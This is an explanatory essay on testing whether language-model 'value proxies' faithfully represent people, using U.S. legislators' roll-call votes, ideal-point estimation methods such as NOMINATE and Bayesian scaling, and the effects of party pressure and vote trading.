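# Testing whether language models faithfully represent a person's political values, using roll-call votes and ideal points

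## The question, and why legislators are a good test

A value proxy is an AI agent that votes, advises or bargains for a person according to that person's values. Researchers have proposed such agents for ballot measures, shareholder meetings and national legislation. All of these uses depend on the agent representing the person faithfully, which is hard to check. An agent can recommend a plausible vote for plausible reasons and still be wrong about the person. It may have answered for a typical member of some group, for example by giving a retired farmer the votes it expects from retired farmers in general, or it may have passed on leanings it picked up in training.

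The agents run on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. If someone asks whether the minimum wage should rise but doesn't describe a particular voter, the model will usually still answer yes or no. Its answers to many such policy questions show its default position. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected these answers from four models that newer ones have since surpassed: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. On contested policies, the default answers leaned liberal.

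Conditioning means giving the model information about a person so that it answers as that person would. The simplest way is to put the information in the prompt. Fulay and colleagues, for example, gave a model a voter's biography followed by a policy proposal, and asked for a reason and a yes or no. With retrieval, a search program finds passages in the person's records that are relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the person's choices.

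Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, write the prediction as P(y = 1 | x, p), the probability that a person votes yes given some information x about the person and the text p of the proposal. Under prompting, the same model is used for everyone, so any difference between two people's predicted votes on the same proposal must come from x. But x never describes a person completely, and the model fills in the rest from its training, which brings stereotypes and the model's own defaults into the prediction.

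### Who proposes political proxies, and for what

César Hidalgo introduced "augmented democracy" in 2018, before today's chatbots, as Gudiño-Rosero (2026) recounts in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis at Toulouse. Voters now choose every few years between candidates who each come with a fixed bundle of policies. A "digital twin", a software agent trained on one citizen's preferences, could instead express that citizen's view on each policy. Gudiño-Rosero says the agent must represent the citizen accurately enough before it can extend the citizen's participation. Gudiño-Rosero also builds agents of Swiss lawmakers from their parliamentary records.

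Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, takes the idea furthest. Every citizen would have an agent built around their opinions, ethical intuitions and preferences about public spending, and this "democratic swarm" would read and vote on every bill. Owners could step in whenever they liked. Lavi takes three objections seriously: that people (and the agents, through the media they read) can be manipulated, that digital voting endangers the secret ballot, and that leaders strong enough to set up the system would have to give up their power. Lavi answers the last objection with a wager like Pascal's, arguing that a system nobody develops will certainly never be used. Lavi sets aside errors and bias in the models because other researchers are studying them and the proposal assumes a solution. A test of fidelity examines this large assumption.

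Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take a more gradual approach in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They start with an assistant that advises on donations, candidates and ballot initiatives. They treat proxies that cast votes themselves as far more speculative, and a legislature of millions of debating proxies as more radical still. Their proxy would consult its owner only when past behaviour doesn't make the answer clear. They concede that it might misrepresent its owner or lean toward the views of the company that built it, and they suggest that it check its guesses with the owner to learn how often to ask. But a proxy that has mistaken a stereotype for the person may be confident in the very cases where it should ask. They also fear that citizens who leave the arguing to proxies will stop forming convictions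 of their own, a problem that greater accuracy would not solve.

AI representatives may first be used in shareholder votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2 percent of those eligible took part. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. The fund would add up the predicted votes, weighting each by the amount invested. Errors in different directions tend to cancel in that total, but errors that all lean toward the model's default accumulate, so the fund's vote would partly reflect that default rather than the investors' views.

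In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, reports that JPMorgan is replacing human advisers with an AI system, Proxy IQ, for shareholder votes covering $7 trillion of client assets, though the bank had given few details. Hall thinks citizens need similar help. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions and a 128-page official guide. Hall told Gilson (2026), in *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy*, that he imagined a digital twin that would monitor school boards and city councils for people too busy to attend. He also warned that models' answers to political questions sometimes reflect the models' own values.

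### What makes legislators testable

Unlike most citizens, legislators leave a record against which a proxy can be checked, in the form of roll-call votes. The U.S. Senate defines a roll-call vote as one in which members vote "yea" or "nay" and the names on each side are recorded. A voice vote records neither names nor a tally. Voteview's *About the project* describes a public database, begun by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, that holds every roll call in the history of Congress.

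Individual legislators have long voting records. Susan Collins of Maine cast her 10,000th consecutive Senate roll-call vote in June 2026, in a run that began in 1997 (Office of Senator Susan Collins, *Senator Collins Casts 10,000th Consecutive Vote*). In 2025 alone, the Senate took 659 votes (KERO, *Congress wrapped*) and the House took 361, excluding quorum calls (Roll Call, *Vote studies*, 2026). Nearly all of these votes are yes or no, so a prediction can be marked right or wrong without interpreting an essay.

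The votes are also dated, so a tester can choose ones cast after the model's training cutoff, the date after which events are absent from its training data. If the model can't search the web either, the tester can be fairly sure that it is predicting the result rather than recalling it from training. A vote that is kept from the model and used only to check its prediction is called a held-out vote.

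None of this would help much if members of a party all voted alike, because the party label would then be enough to predict their votes, as it nearly was in 2025. Roll Call counts a "party unity vote" whenever the majority of one party opposes the majority of the other, and a record 85.3 percent of all roll calls in Congress that year met the definition. On those votes, House Republicans sided with their party 95 percent of the time on average and House Democrats 93 percent. A party-line baseline, which uses only a member's party, would therefore predict these votes very well. It would have been perfect for 34 House Democrats and 29 House Republicans, so those votes couldn't show whether a model had learned anything about these members beyond their party.

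The informative members are those who sometimes vote against their party. Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat, did so on 35.9 percent of unity votes, so the baseline of predicting a party-line vote is right about him only 64.1 percent of the time. Among House Republicans, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania opposed his party on 18.9 percent and Thomas Massie of Kentucky on 11.7 percent. To predict these dissenting votes, cast against the majority of a member's own party, a model has to know more about the member than their party. State legislatures offer more cases. The Texas Tribune (2025) ranked members of the Texas House by their roll-call votes and found differences among the Democrats, although even the most conservative Democrat had a clearly more liberal record than any Republican.

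Legislators are also unusual people, which makes it hard to generalise from them. A model may know a senator from thousands of news stories before anyone conditions it, but it will have no such knowledge of the senator's neighbour. Party discipline also affects how legislators vote. Fitzpatrick's rate of dissent fell from 28.1 percent in 2024, under a Democratic president, to 18.9 percent the next year, under a Republican one. Mike Lawler of New York went from 18.6 percent to 9 percent. Their values probably didn't change that much in a year, but the agenda and the pressure on them did. Legislators also have staff to advise them and opponents who will point out a reversal, so they are more consistent than a citizen who may never have thought about a question until it appears on the ballot.

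A model's success with legislators is only partial evidence that it can represent ordinary people. Failure is stronger evidence that it can't, because if a model cannot place a person with a thousand public votes, there is little reason to trust it to place someone with ten survey answers. Even this evidence is imperfect, since a model may miss a legislator's vote because pressure from a party leader decided it, and citizens filling in ballots at home don't face that kind of pressure.

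### Three meanings of "faithful"

Fidelity, as a measured quantity, has a narrow sense, in which a simulation matches the person's next vote, and a broader one, in which it matches the person's overall position. For legislators, that position is the ideal point, a place on one or more scales that political scientists infer from who voted with whom on each roll call. A simulation can match most votes and still misplace the person. Suppose two simulations of a centrist each get 90 out of 100 votes right. One makes five errors in the liberal direction and five in the conservative direction, which leaves the centrist roughly in place. The other makes all ten errors in the liberal direction, which makes the centrist look like a moderate liberal.

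A simulation might also be faithful to the person's reasons or deeper interests, which votes reveal poorly. If one member opposes a spending bill because it spends too much and another because it spends too little, both votes are recorded as nays. Hall could judge this kind of faithfulness because he was the person being simulated. When his own agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, advised him to oppose a shareholder proposal at Microsoft, he recognised the reasoning as his. An outside tester can't do the same for a legislator with any certainty.

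Representing people's deeper interests raises an old dispute about what a representative is for. In November 1774 Edmund Burke addressed the voters of Bristol after a colleague had spoken in favour of binding instructions from constituents. In *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Burke grants that the voters' wishes should have great weight but refuses to be bound by them: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". He argues that lawmaking is a matter of reason, and that it makes no sense for one set of men to deliberate while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, decides without hearing the arguments. He adds that Parliament is the assembly of one nation, so a member should not serve a local interest against the good of the whole.

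Political theorists call Burke's kind of representative a trustee, who follows their own understanding of the best action, while a delegate follows the expressed preferences of the people represented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Hanna Pitkin argues that both sides are right, because a representative must really act, yet the represented must somehow act through them. Andrew Rehfeld objects that the two terms combine three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment they use, and how far they respond to sanctions such as losing an election. These distinctions apply well to software, since a proxy could aim only at its owner's good and be easy for the owner to dismiss, yet still rely on its own judgment about what that good is.

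Burke's argument from distance has some force here, since the proxy will have read the whole bill and the owner will not. But the judgment replacing the owner's would come from a company's training process. When Fulay and colleagues had models vote in synthetic voters' long-term interests, the votes on contested policies moved toward the models' defaults. The proposals tend to blur the choice between following the owner's views and using the proxy's own judgment. Lavi calls the agents delegates but then compares them to a hired lawyer with independent expertise, while the plan for AI shareholder representatives includes the hope that they will one day vote as the investor would with more time and knowledge. Held-out votes can test only the delegate's part of the job, because they record how a person voted and not how that person would have voted after a month of study.

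### The test in five steps

Take an imaginary Republican representative, Ellen Marsh, who has cast 1,000 roll-call votes and who sides with the Democrats whenever she leaves her party.

1. The tester divides her record. The model may learn from the first 800 votes. The last 200, all from after the model's training cutoff, stay hidden. On 180 of these Marsh voted with her party's majority and on 20 she dissented.
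2. The tester conditions the model on Marsh, for instance with a prompt that gives her party, her district and a selection of her earlier votes.
3. For each held-out vote, the tester describes the bill and asks how Marsh would vote. Then the tester puts the same 200 bills to the model without mentioning Marsh or anyone else, to find its default position.
4. The tester scores the predictions. The party-line baseline gets 180 right, or 90 percent. Say the model gets 186, or 93 percent, made up of 176 of the loyal votes and 10 of the 20 dissenting ones. It has learned something about Marsh that her party label does not contain, and it has missed half of what sets her apart.
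5. The tester treats the 200 simulated votes as though a real member had cast them, estimates an ideal point from them, and compares it with Marsh's own. The direction of any gap matters as much as its size. Marsh sits to the left of most Republicans. If the simulated Marsh lies to her right, the model has probably produced a typical Republican. If it lies to her left, and the model's default position lies there too, the error looks like drift toward the default.

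The simulated Marsh missed ten real dissents and invented only four, so it would probably land to the right of the real one. If the model's default is liberal, a Democrat who sometimes votes with Republicans would be a less useful subject for the last step. The middle of her party and the model's default could both lie to her left, so the tester could not tell whether the model was stereotyping her as a typical Democrat or drifting toward its own default. The tester therefore repeats the exercise with many members of both parties, which also reveals compression, in which the simulated members lie closer together than the real ones.

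## How ideal points are estimated from votes

The last step of the test needs an ideal point for Ellen Marsh. To estimate one from her votes, political scientists assume that legislators decide according to a simple model, called the spatial voting model, and find the positions that make the recorded votes most probable.

### One legislator and one bill

Picture a scale with liberal policies on the left and conservative ones on the right. A roll call offers a choice between two points on it: the outcome if the yeas win, at y, and the outcome if the nays win, at n. Each legislator has a favourite point, x, which is the ideal point. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004), in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*, assume that a legislator's liking for an outcome falls with the square of its distance from x. They add a random error to each side for everything the scale leaves out:

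U(yea) = −(x − y)² + error

U(nay) = −(x − n)² + error

The legislator votes yea if U(yea) is the larger. When one line is subtracted from the other, the x² terms cancel, leaving 2(y − n)x − (y² − n²) plus the difference between the two errors. Dividing by σ, the spread of that difference, gives the standard formula:

P(yea) = F(βx − α), where β = 2(y − n)/σ and α = (y² − n²)/σ

F is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Clinton and colleagues mostly use the cumulative normal curve, but the logistic curve, F(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), gives similar results and is easier to work by hand. The ratio of the bill parameters, α/β, equals (y + n)/2, the midpoint between the two outcomes. *To Simulate or NOMINATE?* (Clinton and Jackman, 2009) calls this midpoint the cut-point. A legislator whose ideal point is exactly at the cut-point is indifferent between the two outcomes.

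Suppose Marsh's ideal point is 0.8, a bill would move policy from 0 to 1, and σ = 1. Then β = 2, α = 1 and the cut-point is 0.5. Marsh is 0.2 from the yea outcome and 0.8 from the nay outcome, so her squared distances are 0.04 and 0.64, a difference of 0.6 in favour of yea. The formula gives the same value, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which the logistic curve converts to a yea probability of about 0.65. A member at 0 would vote yea with probability 0.27, and one at 1.5 with probability 0.88.

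A larger β makes the division sharper. With β = 6 and α = 3, the cut-point is still 0.5, but Marsh's probability of voting yea rises to 0.86. A negative β means that the yea outcome lies to the left of the nay outcome, so liberals are more likely to vote yea. When β is close to zero, position hardly matters, and the probability of a yea vote depends almost entirely on α. *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (Gerrish and Blei, 2011) gives the example of a bill congratulating the winner of the World Series. Educational testers use the same formula for exams, with a pupil's ability in place of x. In that setting, β measures how well a question separates strong pupils from weak ones, and α measures how hard the question is.

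Votes reveal the cut-point much better than they reveal the two outcomes. If the outcomes in the example move to −0.5 and 1.5 and σ doubles to 2, β and α stay the same. So no voting record can distinguish a modest bill on which members voted predictably from a drastic one on which they voted erratically. In *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*, Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2015) accordingly warn users to treat the yea and nay coordinates with considerable caution, but say the dividing line between them is safe to use.

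### Ordering four legislators by hand

In practice nobody knows x, β or α at the start. The only data are the votes, as in this invented chamber of four:

| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 | Bill 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cole | nay | nay | nay | yea | yea |
| Avila | yea | yea | nay | nay | nay |
| Dunn | nay | nay | yea | yea | yea |
| Brandt | nay | yea | nay | nay | yea |

We can order the legislators by counting how often each pair disagrees. Avila and Dunn disagree on all five bills, so they belong at opposite ends. Brandt disagrees with Avila twice and with Dunn three times, while Cole disagrees with Avila four times and with Dunn once. The order must be Avila, Brandt, Cole, Dunn. The disagreements between neighbours (2, 2 and 1) add up to the 5 between the two ends, as distances along a line would. In this order, every bill has a clean cut-point: bills 1 and 5 separate Avila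 from the rest, bills 2 and 4 separate Avila and Brandt from Cole and Dunn, and bill 3 separates Dunn from the rest.

But these counts depend on which bills came to a vote, so they are not ideological distances. Avila and Brandt disagreed on two bills, and a different agenda would have given a different number. The table also doesn't show which end is liberal.

If Dunn had instead opposed bill 4, no ordering would fit all twenty votes. The order Avila, Brandt, Cole, Dunn would leave one vote unexplained, but so would Avila, Brandt, Dunn, Cole. Only more votes could then determine whether Cole or Dunn is further from Avila.

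Keith Poole started work on this unscrambling problem in 1978, and Voteview's *How The Optimal Classification Scaling (OC) Program Works In One Dimension* (2001) describes the program he wrote for it. The program can't try every order, because even 50 legislators have about 10^64 possible orders, ignoring mirror images. Instead, it estimates a first order from how often each pair of legislators agrees. It holds that order fixed and places each bill's cut-point where it leaves the fewest votes on the wrong side. Then it holds the cut-points fixed and moves each legislator in the same way, repeating both steps until nothing changes. The first order can be wrong even with only six legislators, as in an example in *Using Poole's Optimal Classification in R* where the first two are reversed until the later steps correct them. The procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best order, but in Poole's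 simulations it always found it or came extremely close.

This method, Optimal Classification, assumes only that preferences have a single peak and fall off equally on both sides. Because it assumes so little, in one dimension it produces a ranking without distances or probabilities.

### From a ranking to a scale

To estimate how far apart members are, a method has to assume something about voting errors. If it assumes that members near a cut-point often vote on the unexpected side and members far from it seldom do, it can infer the distances from the pattern of unexpected votes.

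Suppose a tester already knows that two bills both have β = 2 and that their cut-points are 0.5 and 1.5. A member votes yea on the first and nay on the second. If her ideal point is 1, each vote has a probability of 0.73, and the two together have a probability of 0.53. If it is 0 or 2, the pair has a probability of 0.26, about half as much. So 1 is the best estimate, but two votes are only weak evidence for it. After ten such pairs, her record would be more than 1,500 times as probable at 1 as at 0 or 2.

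In practice, the problem is harder because the bill parameters are unknown too. In one dimension, each legislator adds one unknown and each bill adds two. Clinton and colleagues count 1,168 unknowns for the 105th Senate, which had 100 members and 534 votes that were not unanimous. If the ideal points were known, each bill's β and α could be estimated by an ordinary regression of its votes on those points. Each ideal point could also be estimated by regression if the bill parameters were known. Their program therefore starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly draws plausible ideal points given the bill parameters, then plausible bill parameters given the ideal points. For one small set of Senate votes, Clinton and Jackman ran 1.1 million rounds, discarded the first 100,000 and kept every hundredth one after that.

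The result is the 10,000 sets of values that remained. In this Bayesian approach, an analyst starts with a prior, a rough statement of which values are plausible before seeing any votes, and uses the votes to narrow it to a posterior. Marsh's ideal point would then be a distribution of values, whose average is the estimate and whose spread shows the uncertainty.

### Anchors

Marsh's ideal point of 0.8 has no meaning on its own. If we double every ideal point and halve every β, she moves to 1.6, but her probability of voting yea on each bill stays the same. Adding 10 to every ideal point and adjusting each α to match also leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does reversing the signs of all the ideal points and all the βs, which swaps left and right.

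An analyst has to break these ties by imposing constraints. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing two legislators, for example Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1, which sets the scale's direction, centre and spread. Alternatively, the analyst can require the ideal points to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but this still permits the mirror image. A two-dimensional model needs three fixed legislators. Fixing a legislator's position can cause problems if that person doesn't vote as expected. Gerrish and Blei fixed four members far from the centre, including the Alaska Republican Donald Young, who was one of the two members with long records whom their model fitted worst.

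Anchoring also limits what a change in someone's score can mean. In May 2001 Senator James Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party, and Clinton and colleagues estimated every senator's position from 148 votes before the switch and 349 after it. If all the senators had moved right by the same amount, the votes would have been the same as if the bills had moved left. Clinton and colleagues therefore gave the scores in both periods the same mean and spread and interpreted only relative movement. They found that Jeffords moved left relative to his colleagues. For the same reason, a simulated member's score can be compared with a real one only if both lie on the same anchored scale.

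### How certain the positions are

A member's ideal point is uncertain partly because votes contain chance and partly because the bill parameters are themselves estimates. The uncertainty also depends on where the cut-points fall. Many bills divide the chamber near its middle, so the votes locate members there precisely. In the 106th Senate (1999 to 2001), Clinton and colleagues gave Susan Collins a 98 percent probability of being the 50th senator from the left. They also estimated quite precisely the position of the 33rd senator, whose vote could sustain a liberal president's veto, but 22 senators had some discernible probability of holding that place.

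Members at the extremes are harder to place because few bills divide them from one another. During the 2008 campaign, *National Journal* named Barack Obama the most liberal senator of 2007 based on 99 key votes, a third of which he had missed while campaigning. Clinton and Jackman re-estimated his position under four priors, each vaguer than the last about the bill parameters. His average position moved from −1.37 to −1.84, and the spread around it doubled. The probability that he was the most liberal senator ranged from 11 to 23 percent, and Bernie Sanders was more likely to hold that rank under every prior. John McCain had missed even more votes, but his rank barely changed. A tester should therefore expect less precise targets for strong partisans than for moderates like Marsh.

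When a senator has cast few votes, extra information can make the ideal point estimate more precise. Clinton and Jackman used each senator's party and the state's 2004 presidential vote in estimating ideal points. This improved precision considerably, especially for the senators whose estimates were least precise from votes alone. But the adjustment also moves the estimates for senators with similar labels closer together, which makes it poorly suited to a test of fidelity, since such a test has to measure more than the party label.

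### The NOMINATE family

The scores that journalists quote usually come from NOMINATE, a program that Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1980s. It differs from the Bayesian model mainly in how a legislator's preferences change with distance from their ideal point. Under the Bayesian model's quadratic loss, dislike of an outcome keeps growing with distance. NOMINATE uses a bell-shaped curve that is steep at a moderate distance and almost flat far away, so a legislator hardly cares which of two very remote outcomes wins.

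*Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap* (Lewis and Poole, 2003) gives an example in which a legislator and the yea outcome are both at 1 and the nay outcome is at −1. At typical settings, NOMINATE's bell-shaped utility curve gives a utility of 15 for yea and 15e^(−1/2), or about 9.1, for nay. The logistic curve converts the difference into a 0.997 probability of voting yea, compared with 0.99997 under quadratic loss. If the two outcomes move much further apart around the same midpoint, the quadratic probability approaches 1, while NOMINATE's eventually falls back to 0.5. In practice, this makes NOMINATE less sensitive to an odd vote by an extreme member.

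For large chambers, the choice between W-NOMINATE and the Bayesian model rarely matters. When Clinton and colleagues fitted both to the 106th House, the two sets of ideal points correlated at 0.996, with the differences at the extremes. W-NOMINATE, the version for a single Congress, drops very lopsided votes and members with fewer than 20 votes, so it used 871 roll calls where the Bayesian model used 1,073. The two models differ more on the 99 key Senate votes of 2007. There, W-NOMINATE put 15 senators at the very ends of its scale, which runs from −1 to 1, with standard errors of about 1. Errors that large leave those senators' positions almost unknown. Lewis and Poole calculate these standard errors by simulating a new set of votes from the model's predicted probabilities, re-estimating everyone's ideal points, and repeating this 1,000 times. With full Congresses, the standard errors on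 the main dimension were only 0.03 to 0.08.

NOMINATE usually places members on two dimensions, so a bill has a cutting line instead of a cut-point. Voteview describes the main dimension as liberal versus conservative for most of American history, and says the second captures splits within the parties over slavery, currency or civil rights. Carroll and colleagues report that the second dimension stopped mattering much after 1980. By 2015 one dimension was nearly enough for recent Congresses, and the scores classified at least 90 percent of votes correctly.

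W-NOMINATE scores from different Congresses don't share a scale. DW-NOMINATE, which Voteview uses, puts members from different Congresses on a common scale by using those who served in several Congresses as links. It allows a member's position to change over a career, but it estimates that position from the whole career at once, and the scores of recent members shift slightly whenever a new Congress is added to the data. If a test hides Marsh's last 200 votes from a model but includes her published score in the prompt, the model still gets information about those votes, because they were used to estimate the score.

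| Method | Assumed preferences | What the program seeks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model | Quadratic loss | All plausible positions and bill parameters, given the votes and a prior | A range of values for each member |
| NOMINATE | Bell-shaped curve | The positions that make the votes most probable, within set bounds | A score, with errors from simulated votes |
| Optimal Classification | Any symmetric single peak | The fewest votes on the wrong side | A ranking, in one dimension |

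Clinton and Jackman prefer the Bayesian model, mostly because researchers can extend it easily, but they concede that neither it nor NOMINATE is clearly better at locating legislators. Their preference seems right for testing simulations, because the simulated record may be short, and a method that reports a wide range of possible positions is then more useful than one that pushes a member to the edge of the scale. All of these methods use only the votes, not the reasons behind them.

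### The bill nobody has voted on

An analyst can't predict Marsh's vote on a new bill from Marsh's position alone, however precisely it is known. The formula also requires β and α, which are estimated from the votes on that bill. With Marsh at 0.8, the probability of a yea is 0.65 on a conservative bill with β = 2 and α = 1, 0.35 on a liberal bill with the same cut-point (β = −2, α = −1), and 0.95 on a bill that nearly everybody likes (β = 0, α = −3). In an endnote, Clinton and Jackman call this inability to predict an underappreciated feature of roll-call analysis.

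Once some members have voted on a bill, the model can estimate the bill's parameters from their votes and predict the remaining members' votes. This is much easier than forecasting votes before anyone has voted. The high success rates of scaling methods, such as the 89.9 percent that Clinton and colleagues report for the 106th House, are measured on the same votes used to estimate the model. Comparing them with a language model's score on held-out votes would be unfair.

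Gerrish and Blei proposed estimating β and α from the bill's text. They used 4,447 bills and resolutions from 12 years of Congress, with about 1.8 million individual votes. One of their models represents each bill as a mixture of topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur together, and estimates how much each topic raises or lowers the two parameters. For instance, the model predicted that Democrats would favour bills with a health-care topic. A simpler model uses regression on counts of words and phrases instead of topics. For a new bill, either model estimates β and α from the wording and puts them into the usual formula with each legislator's ideal point.

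They hid a sixth of the bills at a time and predicted the votes on them. Always guessing yea was right for 85 percent of the votes, since most bills that reach a final vote pass easily. The topic model got 89 percent right and the best phrase regression 90 percent. Hiding random bills makes prediction easier, because bills from later in the same Congress help to predict earlier ones. When they trained only on past months and predicted the next three, accuracy fell to 87 and 88 percent, respectively.

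The topic model predicted 93.8 percent of votes on the 2010 health-care law, which split the parties, but only 72 percent on that year's NASA Authorization Act, which had supporters and opponents in both parties. The libertarian Republican Ron Paul was hard to fit even on votes in the training data, with or without the bill text. A better reading of the bills couldn't have fixed that, because a single left-right number didn't describe his politics correctly.

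Kraft, Jain and Rush (2016), in *An Embedding Model for Predicting Roll-Call Votes*, tried to solve this by giving each legislator ten numbers instead of one. They represented each word in a bill by an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways, and averaged these embeddings. The model converts the average into ten numbers, multiplies each by the legislator's corresponding number, and passes the sum of the products through the logistic curve. Training adjusts the legislators' numbers and the conversion together until the predictions fit past votes.

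With ten numbers per legislator, Kraft and colleagues' model reached 90.6 percent accuracy on held-out bills, against 84.5 percent for always guessing yea. With one number, accuracy fell to 83.1 percent, and they concluded that most of the gain came from the extra dimensions. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their formula has no separate α. Without it, a model with one number per legislator can't predict a party split on one bill and near-unanimous support for another. Gerrish and Blei's one-dimensional models had an α and did about as well as the ten-dimensional model.

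The extra numbers do capture some differences among lawmakers, though. Kraft and colleagues gave their model imaginary one-word bills. "Enterprise" separated the parties in the 110th Congress, while "science" divided members within each party. It also set Paul, who opposed both business subsidies and government science funding, apart from Republicans who supported both. Gerrish and Blei (2012) had pursued the same idea in *How They Vote* by letting a lawmaker's position vary by issue.

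The results for the topic model and the embedding model don't show how much either learned about individual legislators. Always guessing yea is a weak baseline, and a model could beat it just by recognising which party would like a bill. Gerrish and Blei tried a separate text regression for each party, but it needed so much memory that they had to restrict its vocabulary, and it did worse than always guessing yea. Kraft and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.645 on the less common answer, which is less encouraging than their model's accuracy. F1 reaches 1 only when a model finds every such vote and raises no false alarms.

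Later researchers used other information. *Party Matters* (2018) combined a bill's text with attributes of its authors. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) estimated senators' positions from speeches and tweets, without using votes.

A language model trained on decades of political argument doesn't have to learn from the chamber's earlier votes what a phrase in a bill implies. Given a new bill and a description of Marsh, it can answer yea or nay without using β or α. But its answers don't give a position on the scale. To turn 200 of them into an ideal point comparable with Marsh's own, the tester still has to estimate β and α for those 200 bills from the real chamber's votes.

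## What a voting record leaves out of a person's values

NOMINATE and the Bayesian model assume that legislators vote for the outcome they prefer, so an ideal point can summarise someone's values only as far as they vote by them. Ellen Marsh may have cast some of her 1,000 votes for other reasons, such as a favour she owed a colleague or a threat from her party's leader. A simulation could therefore match her ideal point while misrepresenting her values, or represent her values accurately and produce a different ideal point.

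### Pressure from party leaders

On the earlier bill with β = 2 and α = 1, Marsh's position of 0.8 gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, which makes her probability of voting yea 0.65. If her party's leader, who controls campaign money and committee seats, presses her to support the bill and this adds 1 to the 0.6, the probability rises to 0.83. A member at 1.3 who is under no pressure has the same probability. If leaders press Marsh equally hard on every bill of this kind, her record will look like that of a more conservative member who votes sincerely.

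To tell the two apart, a researcher needs votes on which leaders don't pressure members. Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, used lopsided votes, because leaders have little reason to offer favours when the result is already certain. They estimated members' positions from these votes, then tested whether party still helped predict close votes after controlling for position. In the post-war House, it helped especially often on procedural votes, such as those on rules for debating a bill, and on budgets, taxes and social security. It seldom helped on moral and religious issues, and never on gun control. An earlier version of the paper (Snyder and Groseclose, 1997) reported strong evidence of party pressure in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995.

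In *The Hunt for Party Discipline in Congress*, McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (2001) tried a different method on House votes from 1947 to 1998. They gave each party its own cutting line, so that a Democrat and a Republican at the same position could vote differently. This fitted the votes only marginally better than a single line for everybody. They also argued that lopsided votes locate moderates poorly, so differences in ideology that the estimates missed could be mistaken for party influence. In *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, Snyder and Groseclose (2001) replied that voting is random enough for lopsided votes to locate moderates almost as well as extremists. They added that measuring party influence by the number of correctly classified votes severely understates it. On Marsh's bill, for example, the best guess is yea whether her probability of voting yea is 0.65 or 0.83,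 so a model that ignores the pressure still classifies her vote correctly.

McCarty and colleagues did find evidence of party discipline in the records of members who changed party, and concluded that it affects where a member's ideal point lies. This is a bigger problem for a test of fidelity than occasional pressure on a few close votes, because the position the simulation has to match already reflects that pressure.

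Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, had long objected that members of a party may vote alike simply because they agree. One response is to measure members' views without using their votes. *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll Call Voting* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) used surveys of members' policy preferences and still found an effect of party, though a survey may not pick up every difference between the parties. *Unbundling Polarization* (Canen, Kendall and Trebbi, 2018) used private House whip counts from 1977 to 1986, in which party officials asked members how they intended to vote to learn whom they had to persuade. It compared these answers with the final votes and attributed between 34 and 44 percent of the polarization in voting to party discipline, depending on the Congress. It also estimated that the two parties' median members were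 about 60 percent as far apart in their own preferences as in standard vote-based scores. Members might have misled their leaders in the whip counts, but they had a reason not to, since they would have to deal with the same leaders on the next bill.

More recently, *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?* (Fowler 2026) used about 14 million individual votes from 1941 to 2020 to compare how the same members voted under different leaders. Members voted more extremely under more extreme leaders. Two cases suggest that this was not just because parties chose extreme leaders when their members were becoming more extreme anyway. Gerald Ford, an unusually moderate House minority leader, moderated the votes even of Republicans who had opposed his bid for the job. And after the Senate minority leader Everett Dirksen died in office, Republican senators voted most moderately during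 the brief period when they had no leader. If Marsh's leaders influence her in the same way, a simulation based only on her own views would predict too many dissents.

### Missing bills, traded votes and strategic votes

Leaders also influence which bills come to a vote. Canen and colleagues' model implies that, of every 100 issues the House majority could have taken up in those years, its leaders ignored 7 that offered them too little, dropped 2 after a whip count and brought 91 to the floor. The dropped bills would probably have split the majority. In early 2017, for instance, Republican leaders repeatedly counted support for repealing the Affordable Care Act without calling a vote.

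An analyst can hardly tell a party's members apart without votes that split the party. Suppose two Republicans have ideal points of 1 and 2, and they vote on 100 conservative bills that all have β = 6 and a cut-point of 0. Each member has a yea probability above 0.997 on every bill. There is a 78 percent chance that they vote the same way on all 100, even though one is twice as far from the centre as the other.

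Legislators sometimes trade votes. Fowler describes two legislators and two bills, each of which needs both their votes to pass. Suppose a member from a farming state values a farm bill at 5 and a harbour bill at −1, while a member from the coast values them the other way round. If both vote sincerely, both bills fail and neither member gains. If they agree to support both bills, each gains 4. Both then look like supporters of harbour spending on the record. An agent that knew the farm-state member disliked the harbour bill, but didn't know about the deal, would wrongly predict a vote against the bill.

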